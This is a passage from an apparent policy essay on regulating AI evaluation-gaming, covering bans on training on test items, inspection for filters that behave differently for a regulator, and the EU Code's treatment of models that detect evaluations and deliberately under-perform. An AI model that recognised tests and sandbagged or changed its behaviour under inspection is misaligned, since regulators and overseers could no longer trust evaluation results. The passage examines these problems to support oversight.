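A regulator can also ban the shortcuts directly, as US law did with the defeat devices that Volkswagen used. The EU Code has a narrow ban of this kind, under which companies agree not to train their models on the inputs or outputs of certain tests by independent evaluators without the evaluators' permission. This partly addresses the problem of keeping test questions hidden.

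A general ban on designing for the test would be hard to enforce, because fixing a failure that a test revealed is also good engineering. Banning specific acts is more practical. An inspector can search training data for copies of test questions, or check whether a filter behaves differently when requests come from the regulator's account.

Models that recognise tests though no one designed them to are harder to deal with. The Code's definition of deception includes a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately under-performs, so a company can't dismiss this behaviour merely because no engineer programmed it. But someone has to detect it, and signs that a model has recognised a possible test may appear only in its internal activity.
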